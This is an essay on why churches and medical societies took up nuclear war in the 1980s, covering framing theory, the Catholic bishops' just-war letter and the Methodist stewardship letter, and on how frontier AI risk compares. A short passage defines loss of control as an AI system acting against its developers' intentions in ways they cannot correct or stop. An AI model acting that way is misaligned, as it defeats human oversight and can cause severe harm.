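# Why nuclear war fit the missions of churches and medical professions, and how AI risk compares

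## The nuclear freeze and what it means for an issue to fit an institution

In the early 1980s many American churches and medical organizations made preventing nuclear war part of their work. On May 3, 1983, the U.S. Catholic bishops voted 238 to 9 in Chicago to approve a pastoral letter that judged nuclear strategy by the church's teaching on war. A year earlier the American College of Physicians, the professional society for internists, had published a position paper on the medical consequences of nuclear war. Protestant denominations and other medical societies also issued statements.

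None of these bodies had an official role in defense policy, and they had plenty of other work to do. Bishops run dioceses, schools and charities, and the College publishes clinical guidance. A small circle of officials and strategists handled warhead counts and targeting plans, and most people were content to leave that to them. The political scholar David Meyer says in *Learning for Effective Peace Advocacy* that it is "astonishingly easy to forget about nuclear weapons".

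One common explanation is that nuclear war suited churches and the medical professions unusually well. This mission fit is the extent to which an institution can handle an issue with the duties, doctrines and expertise it already has. People who worry about advanced artificial intelligence now hope for similar help from churches and doctors, but they are often told that AI fits less well because the danger is more abstract, experts dispute it more, and members' jobs depend on the technology. Testing that view requires some idea of what "fit" means and how to tell whether it mattered.

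### The freeze proposal

Most of the church and medical activity took place alongside the campaign for a nuclear freeze. In 1980 Randall Forsberg, an American defense researcher, wrote a short text called the *Call to Halt the Nuclear Arms Race*. It proposed that the United States and the Soviet Union stop testing, producing and deploying nuclear weapons and the missiles and aircraft built mainly to deliver them, and that each side verify the other's compliance. Neither country would have to give up weapons it already had. Voters in parts of western Massachusetts backed the idea that November, Vermont town meetings followed in March 1982, and in November 1982 it won in eight of the nine states that put it on the ballot. The House of Representatives passed a freeze resolution on May 4, 1983, the day after the bishops' vote. *Friedensbewegung in den USA*, Mayer's German account of the American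 peace movement, reports that by then amendments had weakened the resolution and the campaign's focus had moved from the streets to Congress. The Senate never passed the resolution, and the two governments never agreed to a freeze.

Mayer also stresses how suddenly the movement appeared. The issue's fit with churches and medicine doesn't easily explain that timing, because church doctrines and doctors' duties were already old.

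### Frame alignment

Sociologists call a campaign's account of a problem a frame. A complete frame says what is wrong, who or what is responsible, and what should be done. Frame alignment means linking that account to what a person or organization already believes and values. The term comes from *Frame Alignment Processes, Micromobilization, and Movement Participation* (Snow, Rochford and colleagues, 1986), which drew on fieldwork in the peace movement, two religious movements and several neighborhood movements. The paper makes the strong claim that nobody takes part in a movement without some kind of alignment. It also identifies four ways alignment happens, which *Framing Processes and Social Movements* (Benford and Snow, 2000) defines concisely.

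Bridging connects a campaign with people who already agree with it but have no organizational tie to it. Supporters of the movement to reform Catholic worship did this when they used the Catholic academic world to reach sympathetic clergy and lay professionals. Amplification takes a value the audience already holds and makes it clearer or more pressing. The bishops did this when they applied an old rule, that armies must never deliberately attack civilians, to weapons that could destroy a whole city.

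Extension widens the campaign to include issues that possible allies care about. Forsberg's text counted the money a freeze would save, which gave church agencies working on poverty a reason of their own to support it. Benford and Snow note that extension often starts fights within a movement over purity and turf.

Transformation means replacing an old understanding with a new one. In the early 1980s the Department of Defense asked civilian hospitals to pledge beds for casualties of a future war overseas. Many doctors would have seen this as ordinary disaster planning. Members of Physicians for Social Responsibility (PSR), an American doctors' group founded in 1961, argued that such a war could turn nuclear, that the plan offered false comfort, and that hospitals were acting responsibly if they refused.

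These four processes require very different amounts of change from an institution. A bishop who amplifies an existing rule changes nothing in what the church teaches, while a hospital director who accepts PSR's argument has to stop doing something that previously seemed a plain duty. This difference gives a rough test of mission fit. The fit is good if bridging and amplification are enough to bring an institution in, and probably poor if campaigners have to rely on extension or transformation, however natural the connection seems to them.

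Doctrines are not frames, though the two are easily confused. Oliver and Johnston illustrate the difference with the American abortion debate in *What a Good Idea! Frames and Ideologies in Social Movement Research*. Catholic opposition in the 1960s was based on a body of doctrine about sex, procreation and killing. Physicians who wanted reform held a professional belief that doctors were the proper judges of medical necessity. Oliver and Johnston argue that relabeling these as a "religious frame" and a "medical necessity frame" would add nothing and would hide how deep the beliefs went. Later both sides adopted the language of civil rights, one for the fetus and the other for the woman, so people with opposite convictions used the same frame. In a milder version of this, a Catholic bishop and a cardiologist could both endorse the nuclear freeze for almost entirely different reasons, so a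 comparison with AI has to examine those reasons.

### What makes a frame convincing

Resonance is how far a frame convinces its audience. Snow and Benford proposed conditions for it in 1988, and their review of 2000 restates and adds to them. Four bear directly on churches and doctors:

- Centrality, or how much the belief behind the frame matters to the audience compared with its other beliefs. A church may have views on both killing and zoning, but it will not treat them alike.
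- Empirical credibility, or whether the audience can point to something in the world as evidence. This is about belief and not truth. Benford and Snow's extreme example is the Heaven's Gate group, whose members killed themselves because they believed that a spacecraft was following a comet.
- Closeness to experience, which they call experiential commensurability. A frame does better when it touches people's daily lives than when it is distant or abstract.
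- Fit with familiar stories, or narrative fidelity: whether the frame matches the stories and assumptions of the audience's culture.

The speaker's standing also matters. Benford found that peace groups in the 1980s featured former insiders such as Admiral Eugene Carroll and Daniel Ellsberg as speakers to make their claims more believable. Bishops and physicians were credible for other reasons, and campaigners had good reason to recruit them. Some of the involvement that seems to have come from doctrine may therefore have come from recruitment.

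Decent evidence supports the condition about experience. *What Strikes the Responsive Chord?* (Ketelaars 2016) compared the reasons that more than 5,000 surveyed protesters gave for attending 29 demonstrations in Belgium, the Netherlands and the United Kingdom with the organizers' messages. Messages about everyday life matched the protesters' reasons more often than abstract or technical ones did. Messages that blamed a particular person or organization also matched more often than those that blamed an intangible force. Two Dutch student protests against the same education cuts illustrate the contrast. In Amsterdam, the organizers talked mostly about the knowledge economy and blamed the government and politics in general. Eight months later in The Hague, they talked more about what students would have to give up and named the state secretary responsible.

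By that standard nuclear war was not an easy issue. The strategy was technical, and nobody had ever dropped a nuclear weapon on an American city. Activists also disagreed about whom to blame. In Benford's research on the disarmament movement, some groups blamed the United States, the Soviet Union or both, while others blamed the defense industry, capitalism, runaway technology or a general decline in morality. Freeze campaigners perhaps got around this by asking the same thing of both governments, which let people support the freeze while still disagreeing about the cause.

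Benford also found that the more activists stressed how severe and urgent the nuclear threat was, the less they felt they could do about it. They made up for this by arguing that people have a duty to act whether or not the action is likely to work. Religious bodies and professions such as medicine already had a rich language of duty, so they may have been better placed than most to keep going when success looked unlikely.

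### What frontier AI risk means

Frontier AI risk is the risk of severe harm from the most capable AI systems, through either misuse or loss of control. In misuse, a person gets the system to help with something terrible, such as making a biological weapon or disabling a power grid. In loss of control, the system acts in ways that its developers and operators did not intend, and they cannot correct or stop it in time.

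The difference between misuse and loss of control matters for moral teaching. Misuse involves someone who intends harm, a kind of case that priests and medical ethics committees are used to. In a loss of control, nobody may have wanted the harm, so responsibility has to rest on carelessness or on the decision to build the system at all. Ketelaars's result on blame suggests that this will be harder to convey. An event can involve both if someone deliberately releases a system that nobody can then contain.

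Many serious concerns about AI fall outside this definition. For example, a church statement about lonely people who confide in chatbots, or a medical society's guidance on biased diagnostic software, does not address frontier AI risk. Such statements show that an institution is paying attention to AI, but they are weak evidence that it has taken up the danger comparable to nuclear war.

### Doctrine, danger and cost

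"Fit" runs together several things that can come apart, and the comparison between nuclear war and AI needs at least three of them.

One part of fit is doctrine, meaning whether an institution's existing teaching or professional duty applies to the issue. This covers centrality and most of narrative fidelity. Another part is whether members can picture the danger and believe in it, which includes empirical credibility and closeness to experience. An institution can have one without the other. For example, a church's teaching might plainly apply to AI while its congregation thinks the danger is science fiction.

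The four conditions above have a real gap because they leave out the money, jobs and standing that people can lose by acting. Benford and Snow themselves cite a study by Valocchi of the American civil rights movement, in which the "rights frame" prevailed because of who controlled the funding, which organizations political elites favored, and which ones the authorities repressed. Its cultural appeal had little to do with it. If money and power can determine which frame a movement adopts, they can presumably also determine whether a medical society adopts a position that would hurt its members.

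Agreement alone doesn't seem to make people much more likely to act. In *Linking consensus to action*, De Vydt and Ketelaars (2020) studied supporters of Hart boven Hard ("Heart over Hard"), a Belgian group that organized a march against the government in Brussels in March 2016. Before the march, they asked supporters to describe the problem and its solution in their own words, and scored how closely the answers matched the organizers' frame. Afterwards, they asked the same people whether they had gone. Among the 2,646 respondents in the analysis, those with closer alignment were more likely to intend to go, which in turn made attendance more likely, but De Vydt and Ketelaars call the effect "surprisingly small". Everyone in the sample had already signed the group's founding declaration, so the study compares strong agreement with somewhat weaker agreement, and alignment may matter more at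 the earlier stage of winning people over. Marching is also an individual's decision, while a bishops' conference or a college of physicians acts through votes and committees. Even so, the result leaves a lot of room for other causes, and the burden of taking part is an obvious candidate.

### The circularity objection

The main objection to framing research is that scholars often call a frame resonant only because it succeeded. Benford, who helped found the approach, wrote in *An Insider's Critique of the Social Movement Framing Perspective* (1997) that researchers "work backward from successful mobilization to the framings activists proffered" and then assume that the framings caused the mobilization. They had few studies of failed frames and had not shown that frames affect mobilization at all. Three years later, Benford and Snow found much the same problem in research on contests between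 rival frames, where scholars came close to saying that the winners had the most resonant frame because they won.

With the freeze, it is very easy to infer that the issue fit an institution from the fact that the institution spoke out. A historian who knows that the bishops and physicians did so can say that the nuclear issue suited just-war doctrine and the duty to prevent illness. Had both groups kept quiet, the same historian could have explained the silence just as easily by saying that Catholic teaching leaves much of the judgment about war to governments, and that doctors treat patients and stay out of politics. Since this reasoning can account for either outcome, it doesn't explain why the bishops and physicians spoke out.

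The simplest evidence that avoids this circularity is texts that predate the campaign. If a church had condemned the destruction of cities before anyone proposed a freeze, its doctrine was not a later rationalization. But such texts show only that the ideas were available. They don't show why people used those ideas in 1982 but not in 1962.

Cases of failure help with that. The most useful are periods or institutions with the same teaching but much less action, because a constant doctrine cannot by itself explain a change. Framing scholars have produced few studies of failure. Benford and Snow single out one by Heitlinger, who examined why feminist appeals did badly in the Czech Republic in the 1990s. The communist state had imposed paid work on women, who still had to do the housework, and many came to reject the goal of equality itself. Heitlinger's explanation rests on experiences from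 before the appeals began, so it doesn't depend on knowing how they turned out.

The best evidence for whether belief or potential losses shaped a church's response would come from cases where the doctrine was the same but the potential losses differed, such as two parishes of one church, only one of them in a town that depends on a weapons plant. If both responded to the freeze in the same way, the potential losses probably mattered little. If the parish in the weapons town supported it less, then part of the apparent fit between the issue and churches elsewhere came from their having nothing to lose.

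AI adds a further test because most of the relevant church and medical teaching is older than the campaigns about frontier AI risk. We can judge from that teaching how well AI risk should fit, then check this against what churches and doctors did in 2025 and 2026.

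## Just-war doctrine and the case against nuclear war

Just-war doctrine is Christian moral teaching that sets conditions for going to war and limits on how armies may fight. Its central idea comes from Augustine, who thought that Christians should harm nobody, including enemies, but that love of neighbor could require force when someone attacks the innocent. Later Catholic writers turned that exception into a set of tests. The National Conference of Catholic Bishops applied these tests to nuclear weapons in *The Challenge of Peace* (1983).

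### The tests

The bishops listed seven conditions that a government must meet before it goes to war:

- Just cause: it faces a real and certain danger, such as a threat to innocent lives or basic human rights.
- Competent authority: the people responsible for public order make the decision, and not a private group.
- Comparative justice: the rights at stake are important enough to justify killing, and the government doesn't treat its own side as absolutely just.
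- Right intention: it fights only for the just cause and keeps seeking peace and reconciliation.
- Last resort: it has tried every peaceful alternative.
- Probability of success: the war isn't futile, though a defense of key values against great odds may sometimes be justified.
- Proportionality: the harm of the war doesn't exceed the good that the government can reasonably expect from it.

Two limits apply to the fighting itself. Under the principle of discrimination, an army must never deliberately attack civilians. Proportionality also applies to each strategy and operation.

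Discrimination forbids aiming at noncombatants, without exception. Proportionality weighs the harm an attack does, including deaths nobody aimed at, against the good it is expected to achieve. A pilot who bombs a munitions factory may foresee that families nearby will die. Moral theologians have long allowed such an attack if he doesn't intend those deaths, if they aren't the means by which he succeeds, and if the military gain is serious enough. They call this reasoning double effect. The bishops admitted that it leaves hard cases, such as a munitions factory in the middle of a city. But they thought nobody could rationally count schoolchildren, hospital patients or most industrial workers as combatants.

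A nuclear strike aimed at the people of a city violates the principle of discrimination. A strike on a remote missile silo does not, so its morality depends on how many people the fallout kills and what the strike achieves. If even a small strike is likely to set off a general exchange, little may remain of whatever the war was supposed to defend, in which case there is no reasonable hope of success. Bishops need almost no factual knowledge to condemn the attack on the city, but to judge the strike on the silo they would need to know a lot about radiation, command systems and how frightened officers behave, subjects in which they have no special competence.

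The bishops held that the principles of noncombatant immunity and proportionality bind everyone, but described their own applications of them as "not binding in conscience", though Catholics should take them seriously. Christianity Today's *Catholic Bishops Say "No" to Nuclear Arms* reported that the Pope had recommended this distinction. An editorial in the Jesuit magazine America (1983) predicted that the distinction would puzzle Catholics used to more dogmatic guidance.

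### Cities, first use and limited war

The bishops began with attacks on cities. They wrote that no government may ever use nuclear weapons to destroy a population center, even in retaliation for the destruction of its own cities. The only factual premise this requires is that cities are full of people who aren't fighting. The bishops claimed their highest authority for this judgment because the Second Vatican Council had already condemned the destruction of entire cities. They also concluded that no Christian may carry out an order deliberately aimed at killing noncombatants, which presumably applies to officers in missile silos.

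First use was harder to judge because NATO expected to fire tactical nuclear weapons if it began losing a conventional war in Europe, probably at military targets and perhaps in small numbers. The bishops objected that such a war would spread until the harm exceeded any rational political purpose. They relied on expert witnesses and former officials, including General A. S. Collins, once deputy commander of the U.S. Army in Europe. Collins had written that he saw no way to control escalation, given how little commanders would know and how little time they would have. The bishops could see no situation in which starting a nuclear war would be justified. They were more cautious on policy, urging NATO to move rapidly toward a pledge of no first use but accepting that this would take time and require an adequate non-nuclear defense. They said people of good will could differ on this judgment.

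In the third case, an enemy has already used nuclear weapons and the United States wants to answer with a limited strike. The relevant test is reasonable hope of success. The bishops conceded that the technical debate was inconclusive, but they asked whether leaders would know what was happening, whether commanders could keep to military targets amid the destruction, and whether anyone could rule out computer errors. They also suggested that even a "limited" war would kill millions. They put the burden of proof on those who said the limits would hold. This falls short of a flat prohibition, and much of the later argument about deterrence depends on that difference.

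Shifting the burden of proof seems a reasonable way to handle expert disagreement when the possible harm is this large, because the bishops didn't have to show that escalation was certain. It was also the easiest part of their argument to attack. The Catholic philosopher Michael Novak replied in Crisis Magazine's *Moral Clarity in the Nuclear Age Part II* that total escalation was only one possibility, that history is full of surprises, and that prudent leaders must plan for other outcomes.

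### Sixty targets in Moscow

The Reagan administration responded to the rule about cities by saying that the United States didn't aim at them. In January 1983 William Clark, the national security adviser, wrote to Joseph Bernardin, the archbishop who chaired the drafting committee, that the country "does not target the Soviet civilian population as such" and instead threatened the Soviet armed forces and the industry that sustained them. The bishops accepted that this policy met the requirement of discrimination, at least in principle.

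They then considered where the targets were. According to their advisers, the American war plan identified 60 military targets inside Moscow and 40,000 across the Soviet Union. If one of the 60 is a command headquarters, the planner wants to destroy the headquarters and has no wish to kill the people in the surrounding apartments. He would consider the strike a complete success if they had all left the day before, so the strike meets the requirement of discrimination.

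Under proportionality, those people count in full whatever the planner intended, and he has to ask whether destroying the headquarters is worth their lives. One headquarters might be important enough, but the plan has another 59 targets. Each further strike probably achieves less, because a wrecked capital directs few armies, and by the end the strikes have destroyed the city. Administration officials agreed with the bishops that in a substantial exchange, the deaths from attacks on military targets would be almost indistinguishable from the deaths in direct attacks on cities. The only remaining difference is the planner's intention. The bishops thought it perverse to justify killing a million people "indirectly" because they "happened to live near" a military target. They judged that such a strike could be disproportionate even if it was not intentionally indiscriminate.

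Clark replied that if Washington promised never to strike inside cities, Moscow would have a reason to move its forces there. That is a good argument against announcing such a restriction, but it doesn't reduce the number of people a strike would kill.

### Threatening what one may not do

Deterrence means preventing an attack by threatening retaliation. The National Conference of Catholic Bishops condemned most conceivable forms of retaliation but still gave deterrence a "strictly conditioned moral acceptance". The bishops relied on Pope John Paul II, who had told the United Nations in June 1982 that deterrence could still be acceptable as a step toward disarmament. Their acceptance rested on the premise that a balance of forces helped, for the time being, to prevent both nuclear war and the domination of weaker countries.

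The bishops set these conditions using their own prudential judgment. Nuclear weapons could exist only to prevent others from using theirs, which ruled out plans to fight and "prevail" in a long nuclear war. The United States should have enough weapons to deter and not seek superiority. It should also judge every new weapon by whether it made disarmament more likely. The bishops therefore opposed missiles that seemed useful mainly for striking first. They also called for a halt to new nuclear systems in nearly the same words as the freeze proposal, though they explained in a footnote that they didn't want to be identified with any one political initiative.

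But Catholic moralists had traditionally held that seriously intending a wrong is itself wrong, even if the intention is conditional. *Nuclear Deterrence and the Problem of Intention*, Richard McCormick's review of the debate from the time of the letter, gives the example of a man who is already, morally, an adulterer because he says he will commit adultery if the weather is too bad for tennis. The American bishops had applied the same idea to nuclear weapons in 1976, when they wrote that it was wrong even to threaten civilians as part of a strategy of deterrence, as Crisis Magazine recalled in *The Apostolic Mission of Catholic Bishops in the Political Order*.

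The theologian Germain Grisez stated the argument as a syllogism: it is always wrong to intend to kill the innocent, even reluctantly and conditionally; American deterrence includes that intention; therefore American deterrence is wrong.

One reply was that a country can keep the weapons without intending to use them. Cardinal John Krol had taken roughly this position in Senate testimony in 1979, and the Jesuit Francis Winters argued that the arsenal alone was enough to deter. McCormick reports serious objections. John Langan, another Jesuit, thought a settled intention never to fire would make the weapons "literally useless". Francis Meehan argued that chains of command, operating procedures and computers amount to a readiness to fire, regardless of what any one person privately intends. Novak called an arsenal without the will to use it "an inert weapon backed up by a public lie".

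David Hollenbach, also a Jesuit, separated the intention to use nuclear weapons, which he thought was never permissible, from the intention to avoid war. He proposed judging each policy by whether it made war less likely and arms reductions more likely. The bishops' conditions look a lot like his. McCormick wasn't sure this solved the problem, because a government that avoids war by seriously threatening to use the weapons seems to intend their use as a means, however good its end.

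Langan argued instead that some nuclear strike might be legitimate, for example one between two battleships far out at sea, and that if so, a country may in principle own nuclear weapons. McCormick granted the example but asked how it could justify an arsenal that had nothing to do with battleships.

Novak argued that the word "intention" was misleading people. A policeman, a burglar and a murderer may all carry guns, but the policeman hopes never to fire his and would do so only within the law. Similarly, those who maintain a deterrent intend above all that nobody ever uses it. The comparison depends on the weapon having a just use. A policeman may shoot a gunman but may not threaten to shoot the gunman's neighbors, even if the threat works. Novak favored a mixture of threats against military forces and threats that, as he acknowledged, held people in cities hostage, and the comparison doesn't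 justify threats against cities. One respondent wrote in Crisis Magazine's *We Won't Because We Will* that Novak's letter gave him the pleasure of watching "a first-class lawyer arguing a manifestly bad case".

Grisez later wrote a book with John Finnis and Joseph Boyle that accepted the syllogism's full conclusion. They agreed that deterrence had helped prevent war and that giving it up would probably mean Soviet domination, but they still held that the West must give it up. George Weigel, a Catholic writer on war and peace, answered them in 1988 in Crisis Magazine's *Just Say No*. He argued that if America disarmed alone, the Soviet Union might well attack China, so disarmament could cause the nuclear war it was meant to avoid. This shows how much harm their position might do, but it doesn't refute them, since they deny that any consequence can justify an intention to murder.

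The bishops asked, "May a nation threaten what it may never do?" but did not answer the question in their final letter. Earlier drafts had discussed intention, and McCormick noted that the final version did not. The bishops' position can probably be made consistent, but only barely, because they expressed profound skepticism about any use of nuclear weapons without quite ruling out every retaliatory strike on a military target. That left some use that a government might legitimately intend. McCormick would have preferred them to admit that the country was in a situation it should never have entered, in which possessing nuclear weapons was "at best only tolerable".

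### Three drafts and a vote

The bishops set up the drafting committee after their November 1980 meeting. According to the Catholic Review, its members ranged from John O'Connor, a former rear admiral and chief of Navy chaplains, to Thomas Gumbleton, who had been president of the Catholic peace group Pax Christi USA. Weigel, citing Jim Castelli's history of the letter, says Bernardin's one ground rule was that the committee would not support unilateral nuclear disarmament under any circumstances. Weigel reasonably asked how a principled analysis could exclude a conclusion before it began. The rule is a reason not to treat the letter as a simple deduction from doctrine, because a political judgment had already limited what the committee could conclude.

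Bernardin sent the first draft to the bishops in June 1982, and the White House soon had a copy. *Soviet "Active Measures" and the Freeze*, a folder in the Reagan Library, contains a reply that National Security Council staff drafted that July for Clark to send to Clare Boothe Luce, an adviser to a Catholic peace center. ("Active measures" was the term for Soviet covert influence operations.) The staff complained that the bishops' draft left out American arms-control proposals, including an offer to cut ballistic missile warheads by a third, and that it misunderstood American targeting. They also objected to a pledge of no first use, because nobody could verify it and Moscow might conclude that it could safely attack Western Europe with conventional forces. They argued that escalation becomes a danger as soon as major powers fight at all, so the priority is to deter any war. Otherwise, they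 found the bishops' position on deterrence "remarkably consistent with current U.S. policy".

The second draft followed in November, and readers examined it closely. Krol had told senators that if hope of disarmament disappeared, the church would "almost certainly" have to condemn possession of nuclear weapons. Crisis Magazine's *The Phenomenon of Rhetoric* complained that the new draft had dropped the "almost". Crisis Magazine's *Making Deterrence Work* went further and said the draft's logic ultimately led to unilateral disarmament.

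In January 1983 American bishops met European colleagues at the Vatican. Bernardin said afterwards that they agreed on principles but differed over how to apply them to "concrete reality", according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Bishops end Vatican talks on A-arms pastoral letter*. The Press, in *Catholic bishops end their N-summit* (1983), placed the English and Scottish bishops closer to the Americans. The doctrine evidently looked different to people who thought they might suffer from its application. The issue was immediate for West Germans, whose country had no nuclear weapons and lay where the war would start. Crisis Magazine's *A Letter from Germany to U.S. Bishops* called no first use of nuclear weapons an old Soviet demand, meant to shake German faith in American protection.

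The third draft was more cautious. Crisis Magazine's *The Bishops' Pastoral*, a largely approving review, credited it with separating moral teaching from policy advice more clearly, describing the Soviet threat more fully, and recognizing that no first use would require changes in conventional forces. Newspapers attributed much of this to White House pressure. Father Bryan Hehir, who helped write the letter, disagreed. He said in The Harvard Crimson's *Bishops' Letter Author Claims Clergy Shift* that Clark's letters had led to two additions, which mentioned the commitment not to attack population centers and the administration's arms proposals. Christianity Today reported the same two. The draft had also softened a call to "halt" new nuclear weapons to "curb", and the bishops restored "halt" in Chicago.

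Some of the nine votes against the letter came from defenders of traditional just-war thinking, among whom Weigel names Philip Hannan of New Orleans and Austin Vaughan. Hannan, a paratroop chaplain in the Second World War, argued that the letter's reasoning would have prevented attacks on German cities and let the Nazis win. Gumbleton and other bishops close to pacifism voted for the letter, although it contradicted some of their most important beliefs. The size of the majority is therefore a poor measure of how far the bishops agreed on deterrence.

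### Critics on both sides

Novak wrote his reply as an open letter. Crisis Magazine's *A Letter from Catholic Clergy and Laity* says its drafters sent it to more than 200 people for comment and gave copies to Bernardin's committee and the Vatican. Novak mainly argued that moral judgment about nuclear weapons must begin with the character of the Soviet Union. By his account, the United States had already tried a freeze, keeping its missiles and bombers at or below 1968 levels while the Soviet Union kept building. He counted 27,300 Warsaw Pact tanks in northern Europe against NATO's 10,500. He therefore considered deterrence a duty owed to the innocent and thought a public unwilling to bear its burden was failing morally. He agreed that NATO should build up its conventional forces, but thought a no-first-use pledge would be destabilizing until then.

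Weigel made a broader complaint in First Things' *The Next Line of Hills* (1990) that the bishops had produced a "weapons pastoral", when Catholic tradition understands peace as a rightly ordered political community. He argued that the nuclear threat had receded because Soviet behavior had changed, and that arms agreements had followed from that change. He also wrote in the Ethics and Public Policy Center's *A Cautionary Tale* that "No Frenchman loses sleep because of the British nuclear force". In *The Peace We Can Make*, Weigel (2026) again described just-war reasoning as a way to ask how force can serve a decent political order. Pope Leo XIV also made a statement on just-war theory that year.

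Both men were probably right that the letter gave too little attention to the regimes that held the weapons. The nature of those regimes matters a great deal for deterrence and first use, where the bishops had to weigh the danger of keeping a threat against the danger of dropping it. It doesn't affect the rule against attacking cities, because children in Moscow are noncombatants under any government.

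Pacifists had the opposite worry. The bishops had honored nonviolence as a choice for individuals, but held that governments must defend their people, by force if necessary. This was familiar to the Catholic pacifist Gordon Zahn, who said in *Peace, War, and the Christian Conscience*, a 1986 lecture, that the church had usually been too willing to support wars. Bishop Leroy Matthiesen, who voted for the letter, had said that possessing nuclear weapons was the same as threatening to use them. On that view, accepting deterrence even conditionally means accepting the threat. The bishops called deterrence transitional but set no date for its end, so a government could accept their conditions and keep its arsenal for decades.

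### What the doctrine gave the bishops

O'Connor and Gumbleton could work on one text partly because just-war doctrine already gave them a shared moral vocabulary. Novak, Grisez and the White House also argued about intention, civilians and proportion, so they were all debating the same questions even when they disagreed on nearly every point.

The bishops also knew who made the decisions. Just-war doctrine requires a competent authority, which in this case meant a few officials with a written war plan. When the bishops wanted to know whether the United States aimed at civilians, they asked the national security adviser and the secretary of defense, and both wrote back.

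Above all, the bishops could forbid a specific act, because just-war doctrine prohibits deliberately destroying a city whatever experts conclude about escalation. The same prohibition already covers using an AI system to kill large numbers of people. But a company that builds an AI system it might lose control of is more like a government that risks escalation or plans strikes on the 60 targets in Moscow. Neither intends the harm, so the question is whether the risk is worth taking. Proportionality applies to that question too. But when the bishops used it to judge nuclear strategy, they had to rely on disputed expert forecasts, and they left Catholics free to disagree with the result.

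## Stewardship of creation and the threat of human extinction

The National Conference of Catholic Bishops also made an argument that doesn't rely on the rules of war. In the summary of their letter, the bishops described people alive in 1983 as "the first generation since Genesis with the power to threaten the created order". In *The Nuclear Dilemma* (1988), the priest and former Notre Dame president Theodore Hesburgh explained that this power meant people could now wipe out their own species and make the planet uninhabitable.

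The argument rests on stewardship, the teaching that the world belongs to God, who entrusts it to human care. The United Methodist Church's *Community of All Creation*, a current statement of the doctrine, cites two passages. In Genesis 1 God calls his creation good several times before any human exists, so nature's value can't depend only on its use to people. In Genesis 2 he puts the first human in a garden "to farm it and to take care of it". Humans are therefore like tenants, who may work a farm but have no right to burn it down. Destroying life on earth would be wrong even if everyone alive agreed to it, because the decision belongs to God.

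### The Methodist bishops' letter

Most of the Catholic letter applies just-war tests. The bishops of the United Methodist Church, the country's second-largest Protestant denomination, instead made creation central to *In Defense of Creation* (1986), which consists of a short pastoral letter and an 84-page study document. Fifty-eight bishops approved it unanimously, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Anti-Nuclear Stand Creates Heat for Cleric*.

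The bishops presented the world as God's creation and a sacred gift for people to receive and nurture, as UM News' *Council of Bishops Adopt God's Renewed Creation* later summarized it. Their November 1985 draft said that "the Creation itself is under attack" and that governments were denying God's sovereignty. The Los Angeles Times' *Methodist Bishops' Nuclear Denunciation Goes Beyond Stand of Catholics* quoted one of them, William Grove of West Virginia, who said, "To hold the creation of God hostage to human systems is blasphemy." If Grove was right, the threat to creation already offends God even if no war ever comes, just as taking a hostage is wrong even if nobody is hurt.

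The bishops made a similar charge in the final document, rejecting a "nuclear idolatry" that "presumes to usurp the sovereignty of the God of shalom" (shalom is Hebrew for peace and wholeness). William Willimon (1987), the minister to Duke University, quoted and criticized this passage in *The Things That Make for Peace*. Several of the strongest objections to the letter came from Duke.

### Nuclear winter

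The bishops based their view that a war between two alliances could threaten all life on nuclear winter, a theory that Carl Sagan and other scientists had published in 1983. In this theory, huge amounts of soot from burning cities would block sunlight and cool the ground, causing crops to fail even in countries that no missile had hit. The bishops warned that only five percent of normal light might get through, that temperatures would plummet for months, and that all land plants would suffer damage or die.

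The theological argument relied heavily on the science of nuclear winter. A war that killed every American and Russian would be an immense crime, but it would leave most of the world's people, plants and animals alive. A nuclear winter would extend the harm to nearly everything that God calls good in Genesis 1. The bishops' case therefore depended in part on a new and disputed forecast. By 1986 some climate scientists were already arguing that the cooling would be much milder than first predicted.

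A milder forecast weakens the bishops' case but doesn't destroy it, because a steward should not take even a modest risk of losing everything in his care. The extinction argument is also older than the theory. In 1963 an ethics professor wrote in Christianity Today, an evangelical magazine, that no Christian may help "put an end to human history". He thought Christians must choose slavery or martyrdom over such a war, and he relied on what many scientists were then saying about thermonuclear war. Because he wrote long before anybody proposed a freeze, at least this part of the theology was not invented later to justify the campaign.

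### The rejection of deterrence

Stewardship alone doesn't settle whether a country should keep a nuclear deterrent. If the threat of retaliation really prevents nuclear war, a careful steward might maintain that threat. The Catholic bishops had accepted deterrence under strict conditions. The Methodist bishops refused to accept it "even as a temporary warrant for the maintenance of nuclear weapons", and Sojourners' *Evangelists Of Shalom* (1986) quotes two reasons they gave.

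The bishops' factual reason was that the arsenals had kept growing, although churches had tolerated deterrence as a step toward disarmament. They concluded that deterrence no longer served that purpose, "if it ever did". Their theological reason was that deterrence had become an "unquestioned idol of national security", meaning that people had come to trust it as they should trust only God. The factual reason could have persuaded a Catholic bishop who watched the conditions of 1983 go unmet. The charge of idolatry would apply even if deterrence kept the peace.

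Yet the Methodist bishops opposed unilateral American nuclear disarmament, as Political Theology's *On War and Peace* points out. They wanted a freeze, a test ban, a pledge of no first use and negotiated cuts, and they spoke of severing the "idolatrous connection" between the ideology of deterrence and the existence of the weapons. Presumably the United States could keep the weapons for a while as long as nobody treated them as a source of security. This position, like the Catholic idea of an arsenal that nobody intends to use, leaves the missiles in place, and Soviet planners would have to take them into account whatever American churches thought of them.

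The bishops' draft also handled just-war doctrine awkwardly. It called the doctrine obsolete because any nuclear war would violate two of its rules, discrimination and proportionality, but a doctrine that forbids every use of a weapon still seems to work well. The United Church of Christ's *General Synod pronouncement and proposal for action* contains much the same reasoning. It says that just-war criteria now rule out war, so the church must move beyond them to a "Just Peace" grounded in God's activity in creation.

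### A duty for everyone

Stewardship added a concern for future generations and the non-human world, both of which are hard to account for under just-war doctrine. Proportionality judgments can include the people a strike would kill, but it is unclear how to count people who will never be born. A steward has to hand the property on, so later generations have a claim from the start. Under stewardship, the non-human world also matters in its own right, whereas a military planner might consider a forest only as cover.

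Stewardship also gives the duty to more people. Just-war rules mainly address those who order wars and fight them, whereas Christians have generally read the command in Genesis 2 as addressed to humanity. The Methodist bishops could therefore tell ordinary churchgoers that "only an informed and caring citizenry can stand in the way" of such destructive power. They also said that the arms race was already doing harm. Their draft put the cost of the American buildup between 1980 and 1985 at more than $20,000 per family of four, money that the bishops thought should have gone to food stamps, school lunches and medical care.

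A duty that everyone shares can be hard for any one person to act on. In Political Theology's *On the 25th Anniversary*, a speaker recalls holding up the document before a Methodist congregation in Des Moines 25 years later. Older members remembered it but knew of no significant follow-up to its call for full-time peace ministries.

Stewardship also covers carelessness. The United Methodist Church's now-expired resolution *Nuclear Safety in the United States* applied Genesis 2 and Psalm 8 to plutonium and other long-lived by-products of nuclear power and weapons. It called for the whole production cycle to be as safe as possible, for the sake of present and future generations. This reasoning applies even when nobody intends a leak, so it fits loss of control of an AI system much more closely than the rule against attacking cities does. A church that accepts the reasoning about plutonium,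 and believes that an AI system is dangerous, already has grounds to ask how safely a company is building it.

### Gordon Kaufman on providence

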